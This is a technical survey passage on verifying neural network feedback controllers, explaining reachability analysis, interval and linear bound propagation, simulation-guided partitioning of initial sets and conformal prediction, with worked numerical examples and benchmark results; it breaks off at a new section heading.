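# Combining trajectory sampling with sound reachability analysis for neural network controllers

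## What simulations show and what reachability analysis proves

A neural feedback loop is a control system in which a neural network computes the control input. Sensors measure the state of a physical system, called the plant. The state might be a car's position and speed, or a drone's height and tilt. The network turns the measurement into a command, the command changes the state, and the cycle repeats. Engineers often train the network by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate a slower conventional controller. The trained network is a long formula of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and nobody can tell from its weights whether the drone will hit a wall.

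To check a controller by simulation, an engineer picks an initial state and runs a model of the control loop forward on a computer to see where it goes. Each run takes little compute but covers only one of infinitely many initial states. Reachability analysis carries the whole set of initial states forward at once, so it can prove that no run of the model enters a forbidden region. However, the computed sets are larger than the true ones. With big networks, many state variables or long time horizons, they can become too large to prove anything, or too slow to compute. Researchers have combined the two approaches in many ways, which give quite different kinds of guarantees.

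### States, sets and specifications

The closed loop is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where x_t is the state at step t, f is the dynamics of the plant and π is the network. Engineers rarely know the initial state exactly, so the analysis begins from a set X₀ of possible initial states. The reachable set R_t contains every state the system can occupy at step t after starting in X₀. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines it recursively, with R₀ = X₀ and R_{t+1} as the image of R_t under one step of the closed loop.

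Many plants move in continuous time, but the network updates its command only at fixed sampling instants, and the command stays constant in between. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) treat this case in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* and take the union of the reachable sets over all instants of a time interval. That union, or any set that encloses it, is a reach tube. The tube matters because checking only the sampling instants can miss a trajectory that crosses a thin obstacle between them.

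A specification states what the loop must and must not do. A common form, "reach-avoid", requires the final reachable set to lie inside a goal set and no reachable set along the way to touch an avoid set. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools. In its cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, for every starting gap between 79 and 100 and all starting speeds within a narrow range. All four competing tools prove this, each in under four seconds.

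No practical method computes R_t exactly for most such systems, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set R̄_t that is guaranteed to contain R_t. Xiang and colleagues state as a lemma why this is enough to prove safety. If R_t lies inside R̄_t, and R̄_t does not intersect the unsafe set, then R_t does not intersect it either. If R̄_t does intersect the unsafe set, the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never visits, so the verdict must be "unknown". A method is sound if its verdict "safe" is never wrong for the model it analyses.

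A sound verdict applies to a physical system only as far as the analysed model matches that system. On the single-pendulum benchmark in the 2026 competition, three tools returned "verified" and the fourth, immrax, returned "falsified". Neither result was wrong, because immrax analysed a different model. Sasaki and colleagues explain that immrax supports only a network that acts continuously, so its developers analysed a loop without the hold between sampling instants, and in that loop the controller does miss its target.

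### Why interval bounds grow loose

The simplest over-approximation is a box, with one interval per state variable. Interval arithmetic propagates boxes by replacing each number in a calculation with a range, so [1, 2] + [5, 7] = [6, 9]. To find a neuron's lower bound, it computes the weighted sum using the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, then applies the activation function. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. This works because the usual activation functions never decrease. One pass through the layers bounds the network's output for every input in the box.

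A one-dimensional loop shows what goes wrong. Let the plant be x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and let the controller be u = −0.5·ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0. The closed loop is

x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), with initial set [0, 1].

On [0, 1] the ReLU is the identity, so x⁺ = 0.5x and the true next set is [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic first bounds the network's output by [−0.5, 0], which is exact. Adding the state then gives [0, 1] + [−0.5, 0] = [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide as the true set. The addition treats the two intervals as independent, although both come from the same x. The lower end of the result, −0.5, would require x = 0 in the plant and x = 1 in the controller at the same time.

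The next step starts from the inflated interval, so the error feeds on itself:

| Steps | True reachable set | Naive interval enclosure | Simulations from 0 and from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 1] | 0 and 0.25 |
| 3 | [0, 0.125] | [−1.5, 1] | 0 and 0.125 |
| 10 | about [0, 0.001] | [−5, 1] | 0 and about 0.001 |

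The real system's uncertainty halves at every step, while the enclosure widens by half a unit, so a stable loop appears to diverge.

The same thing happens in less artificial systems. Everett and colleagues call it "excessive conservatism" to apply both extremes of the control at every state, since outside pathological cases no state receives both. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, say that the naive method in effect treats the controller as an adversary. Their example is a two-dimensional linear plant that is stable on its own, with a linear feedback u = −3x₁ − 3x₂ added to speed up convergence. The naive method cannot certify any box around the origin as one that no trajectory leaves. On the upper edge of such a box, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = ξ, the true feedback pushes inward, but the method also allows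 the command for the opposite point, x₂ = −ξ, which pushes outward strongly enough to overcome the plant's own stability.

Pairing each edge of the box only with the commands that can arise on that edge removes part of the loss. Jafarpour and colleagues can then certify every box whose half-widths have a ratio between 1/2 and 5/4. Keeping the full formula for the feedback widens this range to between 1/2 and 5/2. Linear bound propagation has a similar effect for neural networks. It bounds the output by linear functions of the input, which keeps part of the dependence on x in the plant's equation.

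Interval arithmetic also ignores how neurons inside the network depend on each other. Suppose two hidden neurons both equal x on [0, 1] and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Xiang and colleagues define the excess width as the width of the computed output interval minus the width of the true one. They prove that it is at most γ times the width of the input box, where γ is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices and one slope bound per layer for the activation function. With five layers of norm 2 and slopes of at most 1, γ is 32. The actual excess width can be smaller than this limit, but the limit explains two common observations: deeper networks tend to give looser bounds, and smaller input boxes give tighter ones.

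The shape of the box also adds error. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide, and the next step rotates that larger box. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, while the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. It occurs even without a neural network, and better arithmetic alone does not remove it. Jafarpour and colleagues note that even the tightest possible interval bounds on the dynamics can leave an error proportional to the size of the initial set.

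A longer horizon therefore widens the bounds and increases the computation needed to keep them tight. In one example from *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), a study of guaranteed enclosures for differential equations, at most 10 initial boxes and under 0.31 seconds sufficed up to time 2, while time 4 took 56 boxes and about 20 seconds. The growth depends heavily on the system, and it was much milder for other equations in the same experiments. Analysing several steps as a single problem avoids having to enclose the set in a box after every step. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) distinguishes this "symbolic" reachability from the step-by-step "concrete" kind and identifies scalability as the key challenge for the symbolic approach, because the problem grows with every step it includes.

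### Where the tools stand

The 2026 competition suggests that these difficulties still matter. The benchmark networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which is tiny by modern machine learning standards, yet the list of solved and unsolved instances hardly changed from 2025.

Spacecraft docking is the clearest example of simulation and reachability analysis giving different results. The model has four state variables, and the specification limits the craft's speed according to its distance from the target for 40 seconds. With CORA, one of the tools, simulated runs look stable while the reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear specification. Thin margins probably contribute too. At the worst corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so an enclosure can overestimate the speed only slightly before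 it crosses the limit. With another tool, JuliaReach, the developers were able to prove the property after halving the range of initial velocities.

A reachability tool can return "unknown" for a safe controller because its enclosure of the reachable states is too loose, as happened with JuliaReach on the quadrotor benchmark, which has twelve state variables. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct, but JuliaReach could confirm this only for an initial set one hundredth as wide as the original in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. CORA proved the full property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proved it, in just under an hour, after its developers had split the initial set into 1,024 pieces.

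### Samples inside, enclosures outside

If the simulation is exact, the model can reach every simulated state. Samples therefore lie inside the true reachable set, and over-approximations contain it, so together they bound it from inside and outside. In the running example, the endpoint simulations give 0 and 0.5 after one step, and the naive enclosure is [−0.5, 1]. From these two results alone, we know that the largest reachable value is between 0.5 and 1 and the smallest is between −0.5 and 0.

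These results are enough to settle some specifications. The enclosure proves the requirement x⁺ ≤ 1.2, and the run from x = 1 refutes x⁺ ≤ 0.4. Neither result settles x⁺ ≥ −0.1, because no sample violates it and the enclosure is too wide to exclude a violation. This requirement does hold, but no number of simulations can prove it, so a proof needs a tighter enclosure.

In this example, the endpoints produce the extreme values because x⁺ never decreases as x grows. If the controller were −2·ReLU(x − 0.5) instead, both endpoints would map to 0, while x = 0.5 would map to 0.5. Simulating only the endpoints would then suggest that the reachable set is a single point. In several dimensions, the smallest box around the samples may also contain states that the system cannot reach, so the box is a convenient way to gauge the size of the true set but is not necessarily a subset of it.

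Random sampling can miss a small set of unsafe initial states. If these states fill 0.1 per cent of the initial set, a thousand simulations started from uniformly random points in it will miss all of them with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

### Every initial state, or a stated probability

A sound reachability result has the form "for every initial state in X₀, the trajectory avoids the unsafe set". It holds regardless of how likely each initial state is, but it requires a model of every part of the control loop and a guaranteed bound on every disturbance.

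Sometimes no worst-case bound is known for the error of an image-processing network. Camera images depend on light, dirt and glare, so an engineer who needs a bound may have to make one up. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) therefore aim for a probabilistic guarantee. If the initial state and the sensor noise are drawn at random from fixed distributions, the whole trajectory stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user chooses, such as 0.05.

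Their statistical tool, conformal prediction, recurs throughout this field. It starts from N calibration scores z₁, …, z_N, each a number that measures how badly something went in one trial, such as the largest estimation error during a run. The method assumes that these scores and the score of a future trial are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution does not change when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest and take as the bound the score in position

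k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The future score is at most this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which makes the future score equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in a joint ranking with the calibration scores. It therefore lands among the lowest k places with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Ties can only raise this probability. With N = 199 and α = 0.05, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest score. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on how the network works, which explains much of the method's appeal. The method does need a minimum number of scores, because with too few (fewer than 19 for α = 0.05), k exceeds N and the bound is infinite.

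The probability is taken over both the calibration draw and the future trial, so an unlucky batch of 199 scores can yield a bound that holds less than 95 per cent of the time. For independent scores from a continuous distribution, the standard deviation of coverage across batches is about 1.5 percentage points.

Successive errors within one run depend on each other, so an engineer cannot pool all time steps and treat them as exchangeable. A crude remedy is to compute a separate bound for each of T steps at error rate α/T and add up the risks. For 50 steps and α = 0.05, the error rate is 0.001 per step, which requires at least 999 calibration runs. Geng and colleagues point out that these bounds also grow too conservative as T increases. Taking one score per run, such as the maximum error over the run, avoids the problem because whole runs can be exchangeable even when the steps inside them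 are not.

The running example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose we draw 199 initial states uniformly from [0, 1], simulate one step from each, and use x⁺ as the score. The 190th smallest score will be close to 0.475. The next state from a fresh uniform draw is therefore below roughly 0.475 with probability at least 95 per cent, whereas the bound for every initial state is 0.5. Initial states above 0.95 always exceed the conformal bound, which is consistent with the guarantee. The guarantee fails only if the distribution changes. If the deployed system always started near x = 1, every run would exceed 0.475, but the bound of 0.5 would still hold.

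### Four jobs for a sample

A simulated trajectory can enter a verification argument in several ways, and much confusion about "simulation-based guarantees" comes from running them together.

Sampled trajectories can guide where a sound reachability computation is refined without affecting its soundness. Everett and colleagues, for instance, compare the extreme values of simulated runs with the computed enclosures, then refine the part of the initial set whose enclosure extends furthest beyond those values. Badly chosen samples waste time and leave the result looser than it could have been, but the result is still correct because the method encloses every part of the initial set.

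A sample can also refute a property, because a single counterexample, meaning an initial state whose trajectory violates the specification, shows that the model does not satisfy it. The only risk of choosing samples poorly is missing a violation. However, ordinary simulators round numbers and take finite time steps, so an apparent violation could in principle be a numerical artefact. CORA's developers write that "simulations are not sound", and when a random run violates the specification, they repeat that run with reachability analysis before reporting a falsification.

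With a proved bound on how fast trajectories can separate, one simulation also bounds the trajectories that start near it. The running example has slope 0.5 on [0, 1], so two initial states a distance d apart end up 0.5d apart. The run from x = 0.5 arrives at 0.25, and every other initial state lies within 0.5 of x = 0.5. All next states therefore lie within 0.25 of 0.25, which gives the exact range [0, 0.5] from a single simulation. A cruder slope bound of 1 would give [−0.25, 0.75]. The tightness of the result depends on the bound, and its soundness depends on that bound being proved and on the samples and their neighbourhoods covering the whole initial set.

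Finally, samples can serve as evidence about a distribution, as in conformal prediction. The conclusion then depends on how the samples were drawn. Searching for difficult initial states is the right approach when trying to refute a property, but it destroys the exchangeability that a conformal bound needs and can make the stated probability false.

These distinctions organise the field better than tool names, because one tool often uses samples for several purposes. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines a sampling-based search for violations with bound propagation and branch and bound, which splits a problem into pieces until each one is proved or refuted. If sampling finds a violation, the search ends with a counterexample. Otherwise, the samples add nothing to the proof, which has to come from the bounds.

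## Using simulations to decide how to split the initial set

Interval bounds get tighter as the input box gets smaller, so an engineer with a loose enclosure can cut the initial set into cells, bound the trajectories from each cell separately and take the union of the results. In the running example, x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), cutting [0, 1] at its midpoint gives two cells. On [0, 0.5] the control input lies in [−0.25, 0], so interval arithmetic gives [−0.25, 0.5] for x⁺. On [0.5, 1] it lies in [−0.5, −0.25], which gives [0, 0.75]. The union is [−0.25, 0.75], compared with [−0.5, 1] for the unsplit set. One bisection is therefore enough to prove that x⁺ stays below 0.8, which the unsplit bound could not establish.

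Interval arithmetic still combines one value of x in the plant with a different value in the controller, but two values from the same small cell cannot differ by much. With k equal cells, the enclosure is [−0.5/k, 0.5 + 0.5/k], which is wider than the true set by 1/k, so halving the excess width takes twice as many cells.

That is practical in one dimension. With n uncertain state variables, a grid with k cells per axis has kⁿ cells, and each needs its own reachability computation. At ten cells per axis, the grid has 100 cells for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve.

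Much of this work is wasted. With eight equal cells in the running example, only the first and the last produce values outside the true range [0, 0.5]. Four larger cells could replace the six in between without changing the overall bound. It is hard to know in advance which cells matter, but a few simulations can help.

### Simulation-guided bisection

Xiang and colleagues first apply this idea to a network on its own, without a plant. The user supplies a box of network inputs, a number of simulations N and a minimum cell width ε. The algorithm then works as follows:

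1. Run the network on N inputs, either random or on a grid, and find the smallest box that contains all the outputs. This box is the sampled hull.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole input box by interval arithmetic, and put the input box on a list together with its output bound.
3. Take a cell off the list. If its output bound lies inside the sampled hull, keep that bound and do not split the cell again.
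4. Otherwise, if the cell is wider than ε, bisect it, bound the output over each half and put both halves on the list.
5. Stop when the cells reach the minimum width or the list is empty, and return the union of all the output bounds.

The third step works because the sampled outputs are real outputs, so any box that contains all true outputs must also contain the sampled hull. A cell whose bound already lies inside the hull cannot enlarge the final box, however loose that bound is, so splitting the cell further would not help. The small cells end up where the outputs are close to the edge of the hull.

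Step 3 tests for containment, with no tolerance. The paper's text mentions a tolerance when discussing this test, but in the algorithm ε limits only the width of the cells.

Their first test is a small network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm's tip from its joint angles, which both range from π/3 to 2π/3. An earlier method by three of the same researchers divided this square of inputs into a uniform grid of 16,384 cells, or 128 per axis, and took 4.43 seconds. With 1,000 simulations and the same minimum width of 0.01, the guided algorithm needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds. Both methods returned the same output box, which lies inside the required region with a margin of more than 1.8 on every side.

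The second test is a control loop. At each sampling instant, the algorithm bounds the network's output over all measurements possible at that moment. It passes the resulting set of commands to CORA, which encloses the plant's motion until the next instant. The next round starts from the enclosure at that instant. Xiang and colleagues use this procedure on an adaptive cruise controller that updates its command every 0.2 seconds, in the same braking scenario as the 2026 competition but with a narrower range of starting gaps, from 83 to 86. With 100,000 simulations of the network per round and a minimum cell width of 0.1, the enclosure of the gap never drops below the required distance. The study reports no computing time and no result without splitting, so it shows that the procedure can complete a proof but not how much the simulations contributed.

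The running example shows a weakness of this design. The interval bound on the network's output is already exact, so with simulations from x = 0 and x = 1 the algorithm stops without splitting, and the plant step gives [−0.5, 1] as before. All the looseness comes from combining the state and the command in the plant step, and splitting the network's inputs does not remove it if the algorithm merges the pieces before that step.

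### Splitting the initial set of the whole loop

In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, Everett, Habibi and How (2020) change the order in which the algorithm processes the cells. They note that the original algorithm takes the next cell from a stack, even if that cell has no influence on the outer boundary. Their greedy rule picks the cell whose output bound extends furthest beyond the sampled hull, so every bisection has a chance of shrinking the overall enclosure.

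On the robot arm, with two seconds of computing time, the new rule reduced the error by 80 per cent. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, brought the reduction to 96 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the greedy version because it measured error against the convex hull of the outputs, which only that version can target.

The greedy rule does not always give the smaller error. Everett and colleagues also compared the two rules on random networks, allowing each 100 bound computations. For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the greedy rule with CROWN had an average box error of 0.053, while the original rule had 0.012. For a much deeper network, the greedy rule was better, at 0.118 against 0.203. Some variation of this kind is to be expected, because the greedy rule can use all its computations on one cell whose error is hard to reduce.

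A variant of the method starts from an input whose output lies in the middle of the samples. It grows a cell around that input as long as the computed output stays within the hull, and only the region outside this cell needs splitting. On a network with 50 hidden neurons, the variant produced 275 cells instead of 280, with the same error, so it made almost no difference there.

In 2021 Everett and colleagues extended the greedy rule to the closed loop. The algorithm draws random initial states from X₀, simulates the loop from each over the whole horizon and records the box around the samples at every time step. After computing the reachable sets from all of X₀, it repeatedly picks the cell whose final reachable set extends furthest beyond the final sampled box. If the cell's sets lie inside the sampled boxes at every time step, the cell is finished. Otherwise the algorithm bisects it and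 computes the reachable sets from both halves, starting again at time zero.

Now the splitting does help in the running example. Simulations from 0 and 1 give the sampled box [0, 0.5]. After the first bisection, both cells extend beyond this box by 0.25. Splitting [0.5, 1] gives two cells:

- [0.5, 0.75], with bound [0.125, 0.5], which is finished
- [0.75, 1], with bound [0.25, 0.625], which needs more work

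The same happens on the other side, where [0.25, 0.5] is finished and [0, 0.25] is not. Each further level splits only the two end cells. When these are 1/128 wide, the algorithm has 14 cells and has made 27 bound computations, including those for the larger cells it split. A uniform grid of 128 cells gives exactly the same enclosure.

### Why samples cannot harm soundness here

Let C₁, …, C_m be the cells when the algorithm stops, and let R̄_t(C_i) be the computed enclosure of all states reachable at step t from C_i. The cells cover X₀, so any initial state x₀ in X₀ lies in some cell C_i. The enclosure for that cell is sound, so the state reached from x₀ at step t lies in R̄_t(C_i) and therefore in the union of all the enclosures. Since x₀ was arbitrary, the union contains the whole reachable set R_t.

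This argument does not depend on the samples, so it holds for any number of simulations, including none, and even if the simulations have a bug. It does require three conditions.

The cells cover the initial set X₀ after every step of the algorithm. It begins with one cell that contains all of X₀. Each bisection replaces a cell with two halves that together make up the original, and finished cells stay in the union. The user can therefore interrupt the algorithm at any time and still have a valid enclosure.

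This condition is easy to break in code. The algorithm printed in Xiang and colleagues' paper removes a cell from the list before testing its width. If the cell is too narrow to split, the loop ends, and the final union includes the finished cells and those still on the list but omits the one just removed. If the most extreme output came from that cell, the returned set would be too small. A single line that adds the cell's bound to the union before stopping fixes this. Everett and colleagues' closed-loop algorithm tests for termination at the top of the loop, before it removes a cell.

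Every cell needs a sound bound, even if it looks harmless in simulation. The bound must hold for all initial states in the cell and all permitted disturbances and measurement errors.

The samples affect only the order of the work and when it stops. The proof would be invalid if the algorithm skipped a cell because every simulation from it was safe, or trimmed a computed enclosure to fit the sampled hull, since the simulations don't cover every possible state.

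### What bad samples do cost

Suppose the only simulation in the running example starts at x = 0. The sampled hull is then the single point 0. The first bisection gives bounds of [−0.25, 0.5] and [0, 0.75], and the greedy rule picks the second cell because it extends 0.75 beyond the hull. After splitting that cell, the rule picks its right half, which has an upper bound of 0.625, and it keeps picking the right half after every later split. This happens because the rightmost cell's upper bound is always above 0.5, while no other cell's upper bound exceeds 0.5. The algorithm therefore never splits [0, 0.5], and the lower end of the enclosure stays at −0.25 however long it runs.

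The enclosure is still correct, since it contains the true set [0, 0.5]. But like the unsplit enclosure, it cannot prove the requirement x⁺ ≥ −0.1. With an added simulation from x = 1, the algorithm works on both ends and proves the requirement with six cells.

Under the original rule, if the hull is too small, fewer cells pass the containment test, so the algorithm splits more of them. In the worst case, it produces the full uniform grid and saves no time.

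Good samples can also misdirect the search if the specification concerns something other than the outline of the reachable set. For example, a controller may steer a car to the left of an obstacle from some initial states and to the right from others. The box around the simulated positions then includes the obstacle. If a coarse cell's enclosure overlaps the obstacle but lies entirely inside that box, the algorithm stops refining the cell and the verdict remains "unknown". Refining the cells whose enclosures touch the obstacle would work better here. The 2020 version can use a box, a convex hull or only a lower bound as its target, but all of these describe the set's outline.

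### Times and errors in a control loop

The main experiment of Everett and colleagues in 2021 uses a double integrator, a plant with a position and a velocity in which the command sets the acceleration. The controller has two hidden layers of five neurons and imitates a conventional predictive controller. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one, so an error of 34 means that the set has 35 times the area of the box. The sampled box is slightly smaller than the true one, so all the errors are slightly overstated.

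| Method | Initial set | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and plant separately, CROWN | whole | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Network and plant separately, simulation-guided intervals | whole; network inputs split | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Jointly, linear bounds (Reach-LP) | whole | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Jointly, linear bounds (Reach-LP) | 16 equal cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Jointly, semidefinite programming (Reach-SDP) | whole | 42.57 | 207 |
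| Jointly, semidefinite programming (Reach-SDP) | 16 equal cells | 670.26 | 12 |

The first two rows confirm the weakness seen in the running example. The method of Xiang and colleagues reduces the error about ninefold, but the error is still 44 times that of Reach-LP, which doesn't split the initial set but keeps the link between state and command. For a controller like this one, it is better to preserve that link first and split afterwards.

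Everett and colleagues emphasise that Reach-LP with 16 cells is five times as tight as unsplit Reach-SDP and takes 150 times less computation. This is good evidence for combining quickly computed bounds with splitting, but no evidence for simulation guidance, because the 16 cells form a uniform grid. The paper also shows the greedy closed-loop version on the same kind of problem. The enclosures visibly tighten around the samples, but the paper gives no times or errors for that run.

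### Splitting without samples

Simulations show only indirectly where an enclosure is loose. Another option is to measure how fast the enclosure itself grows. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) does this during the reachability computation. At the start of each control interval, the algorithm propagates every cell for a fraction of the interval, say one tenth, and measures how much the cell's width has changed. It then predicts the width at the end of the interval, assuming that growth continues at the same rate. If the prediction exceeds a limit set by the user, the algorithm returns to the start of the interval and halves the cell along every axis, producing 2ⁿ smaller cells.

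The rule is motivated by a theorem. In its version for a controller that acts continuously, the part of the enclosure's error due to the initial uncertainty is at most e^(ct) times the initial error, where c is the contraction rate. This part decays if c is negative, so splitting is hardly necessary. If c is positive, it can grow exponentially, so it makes sense to split the cells where growth is fastest, when that growth occurs. Loose bounds on the network add a separate error. Bounding the network usually takes most of the computation time, so small cells can save time by reusing the linear bounds computed for a larger parent cell.

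Harapanahalli and colleagues compare their method with others on a double integrator over five steps. Their best run took 0.83 seconds and gave a final set with an area of 0.0075. The greedy simulation-guided method took 2.16 seconds and gave an area of 0.088, almost twelve times as large. Uniform splitting into 16 cells took 3.15 seconds and gave an area of 0.010.

The guided method lost to a plain grid by a surprisingly wide margin, and the splitting rule may not be the only reason. The guided run made 205 bound computations at about 0.01 seconds each, while the uniform run took about 0.2 seconds per cell. The two runs therefore probably used different bounding routines, and the looser one would have put the guided method at a disadvantage. The measure also matters, because Harapanahalli and colleagues appear to score the exact area of the final set, while the greedy rule tries to shrink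 a box around it and leaves cells inside that box coarse. Still, the result shows that simulation guidance is not always better than a simple grid.

The contraction rule helped less on a four-dimensional vehicle model with 200 hidden neurons. Compared with splitting only the initial set, it reduced the computing time from 4.27 to 3.33 seconds and the volume of the final box from 0.803 to 0.787.

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses a simpler scheme without an adaptive rule. It divides the set of states uniformly again at every time step, because cells that start small can stretch later. In the running example, two initial cells have the enclosures [−0.25, 0.5] and [0, 0.75] after one step. Propagating them for another step without further splitting gives [−0.5, 0.75]. Merging them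 into [−0.25, 0.75] and cutting this interval in half before the second step gives [−0.375, 0.625], which is a fifth narrower for the same number of cells.

In higher dimensions, each merger of cells may add states that none of the cells reached. If the algorithm does not merge cells, their number multiplies at every step.

### Where splitting stops scaling

The computing time of a uniform split is proportional to the number of cells, so it is easy to extrapolate. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, the fastest version of Reach-LP took 0.11 seconds with one cell and 1.74 seconds with 16. Halving every axis once would take 64 cells, and dividing every axis into ten would take a million, or about 30 hours at the same rate. Everett and colleagues also analysed a space station model with 270 state variables in 25 seconds, without splitting. Halving every axis of that model once would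 create about 10⁸¹ cells.

Simulation guidance reduces these numbers but probably does not change how they grow with dimension. The robot arm needed 397 cells, about three times the 128 along each axis of the grid, as we would expect if the fine cells form a narrow band in a two-dimensional square. If the same pattern held in six dimensions, the band would be five-dimensional, and guidance would reduce the count from about 4 trillion to some multiple of 34 billion. The running example did much better because its extremes occur at single points, and some larger systems may share that advantage.

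The samples also become less informative as the dimension grows. Suppose the largest output occurs at a corner of the initial set, and a useful sample must lie within the nearest tenth of every axis. Of 100,000 uniformly random samples, the expected number that do so is about 1,000 in two dimensions but only 0.1 in six. The sampled hull is then much smaller than the true range, and the algorithm keeps splitting cells that do not need it. Sampling the corners deliberately, or searching for extreme outputs, would help without affecting soundness.

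The largest test in the 2020 study had only four uncertain inputs. With 100 bound computations, the greedy rule and CROWN reduced the average box error from about 4 billion to 552. These errors look extreme partly because the network has ten outputs. If the errors measure excess volume, the box was still about 1.9 times too wide per output, down from 9 times. Everett and colleagues leave problems with more uncertain inputs to future work.

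Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) still treat scale as the main difficulty in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. They write that reachability analysis "suffers from the curse of dimensionality" and that highly precise methods scale poorly. They combine forward reachable sets with sets computed backwards from the goal and the unsafe states, and report better performance than forward analysis alone.

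*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, which splits more selectively. CLIPPER represents all time steps as one graph, so bounds on a late state still depend on the initial state. It can split the initial set, the disturbances, the state at any intermediate step, or individual neurons. Splitting an intermediate state along one coordinate tightens only the parts of the dynamics that use that coordinate. CLIPPER uses the structure of the plant and the network to choose each split, and it bounds many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors. Akinwande and colleagues prove that splitting the enclosure of a nonlinear function never loosens it if the linear bounds keep the same slopes. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but still call scalability "the central obstacle" for the field.

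## Using samples to tighten bounds on the network's output

Splitting tightens a loose bound by applying the same bounding routine to smaller sets. A better routine needs fewer splits, and samples can help to build one. One can use samples to find candidate linear bounds and then prove that they hold, which keeps the result sound. Intervals estimated from samples can also replace proven ones, but the result is then at best correct with some probability.

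### How linear bound propagation works

CROWN and similar methods avoid much of the looseness of interval arithmetic by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the layer before it. They begin with an interval [l, u] for each neuron's pre-activation value z, the weighted sum that enters the activation function. Interval arithmetic can supply these intervals.

The next step encloses each ReLU between two lines. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0, so both cases are already linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is "unstable", and no single line matches the function on the whole interval. The upper line then joins the two endpoints of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin:

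αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The backward pass starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To find a lower bound, it replaces every ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and every ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is linear in that layer's pre-activation values, which are weighted sums of the layer before. Repeating the substitution for each earlier layer leaves a linear function of the inputs alone. Its minimum over a box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

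In the running example, the ReLU is stable on [0, 1], so the method recovers x⁺ = 0.5x and the exact range [0, 0.5] without any splitting. Unstable neurons make it less exact. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small network with inputs x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]:

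- a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
- c = ReLU(4a − 2b) and d = ReLU(2a + b)
- output y = d − 2c

Interval arithmetic gives pre-activation intervals of [−5, 7] for a, [−10, 18] for b, [−36, 28] for c and [0, 32] for d. The output interval is [−56, 32], while the exact range is about [−33, 18.9].

For CROWN's lower bound, d is stable and equals 2a + b. The coefficient of c is negative, so c takes its upper line, 0.4375(4a − 2b) + 15.75. Substituting both gives

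y ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5.

Now a has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line, (7/12)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5). For b, the choice α = 0 gives the lower line b ≥ 0. Therefore

y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875,

and the minimum, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, is −42. The same procedure gives an upper bound of 24.3.

Most of the remaining gap at the lower end comes from the interval for c. Interval arithmetic combines a = 7 with b = 0 to get an upper bound of 28, but b is 6 at the only input where a reaches 7. The true maximum of 4a − 2b is 22. With 22 in place of 28, the backward pass gives a lower bound of −34.6 instead of −42.

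A better slope recovers part of this soundly. If we bound c's pre-activation value with a separate backward pass and use α = 7/24 for b, the terms in x₂ cancel and the upper end falls to 24.5, which improves the output bound to −37.8. The slopes and the intervals both affect the result, but we can choose only the slopes freely, because any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, while an interval that is too small can make the upper line wrong.

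### Samples that propose slopes

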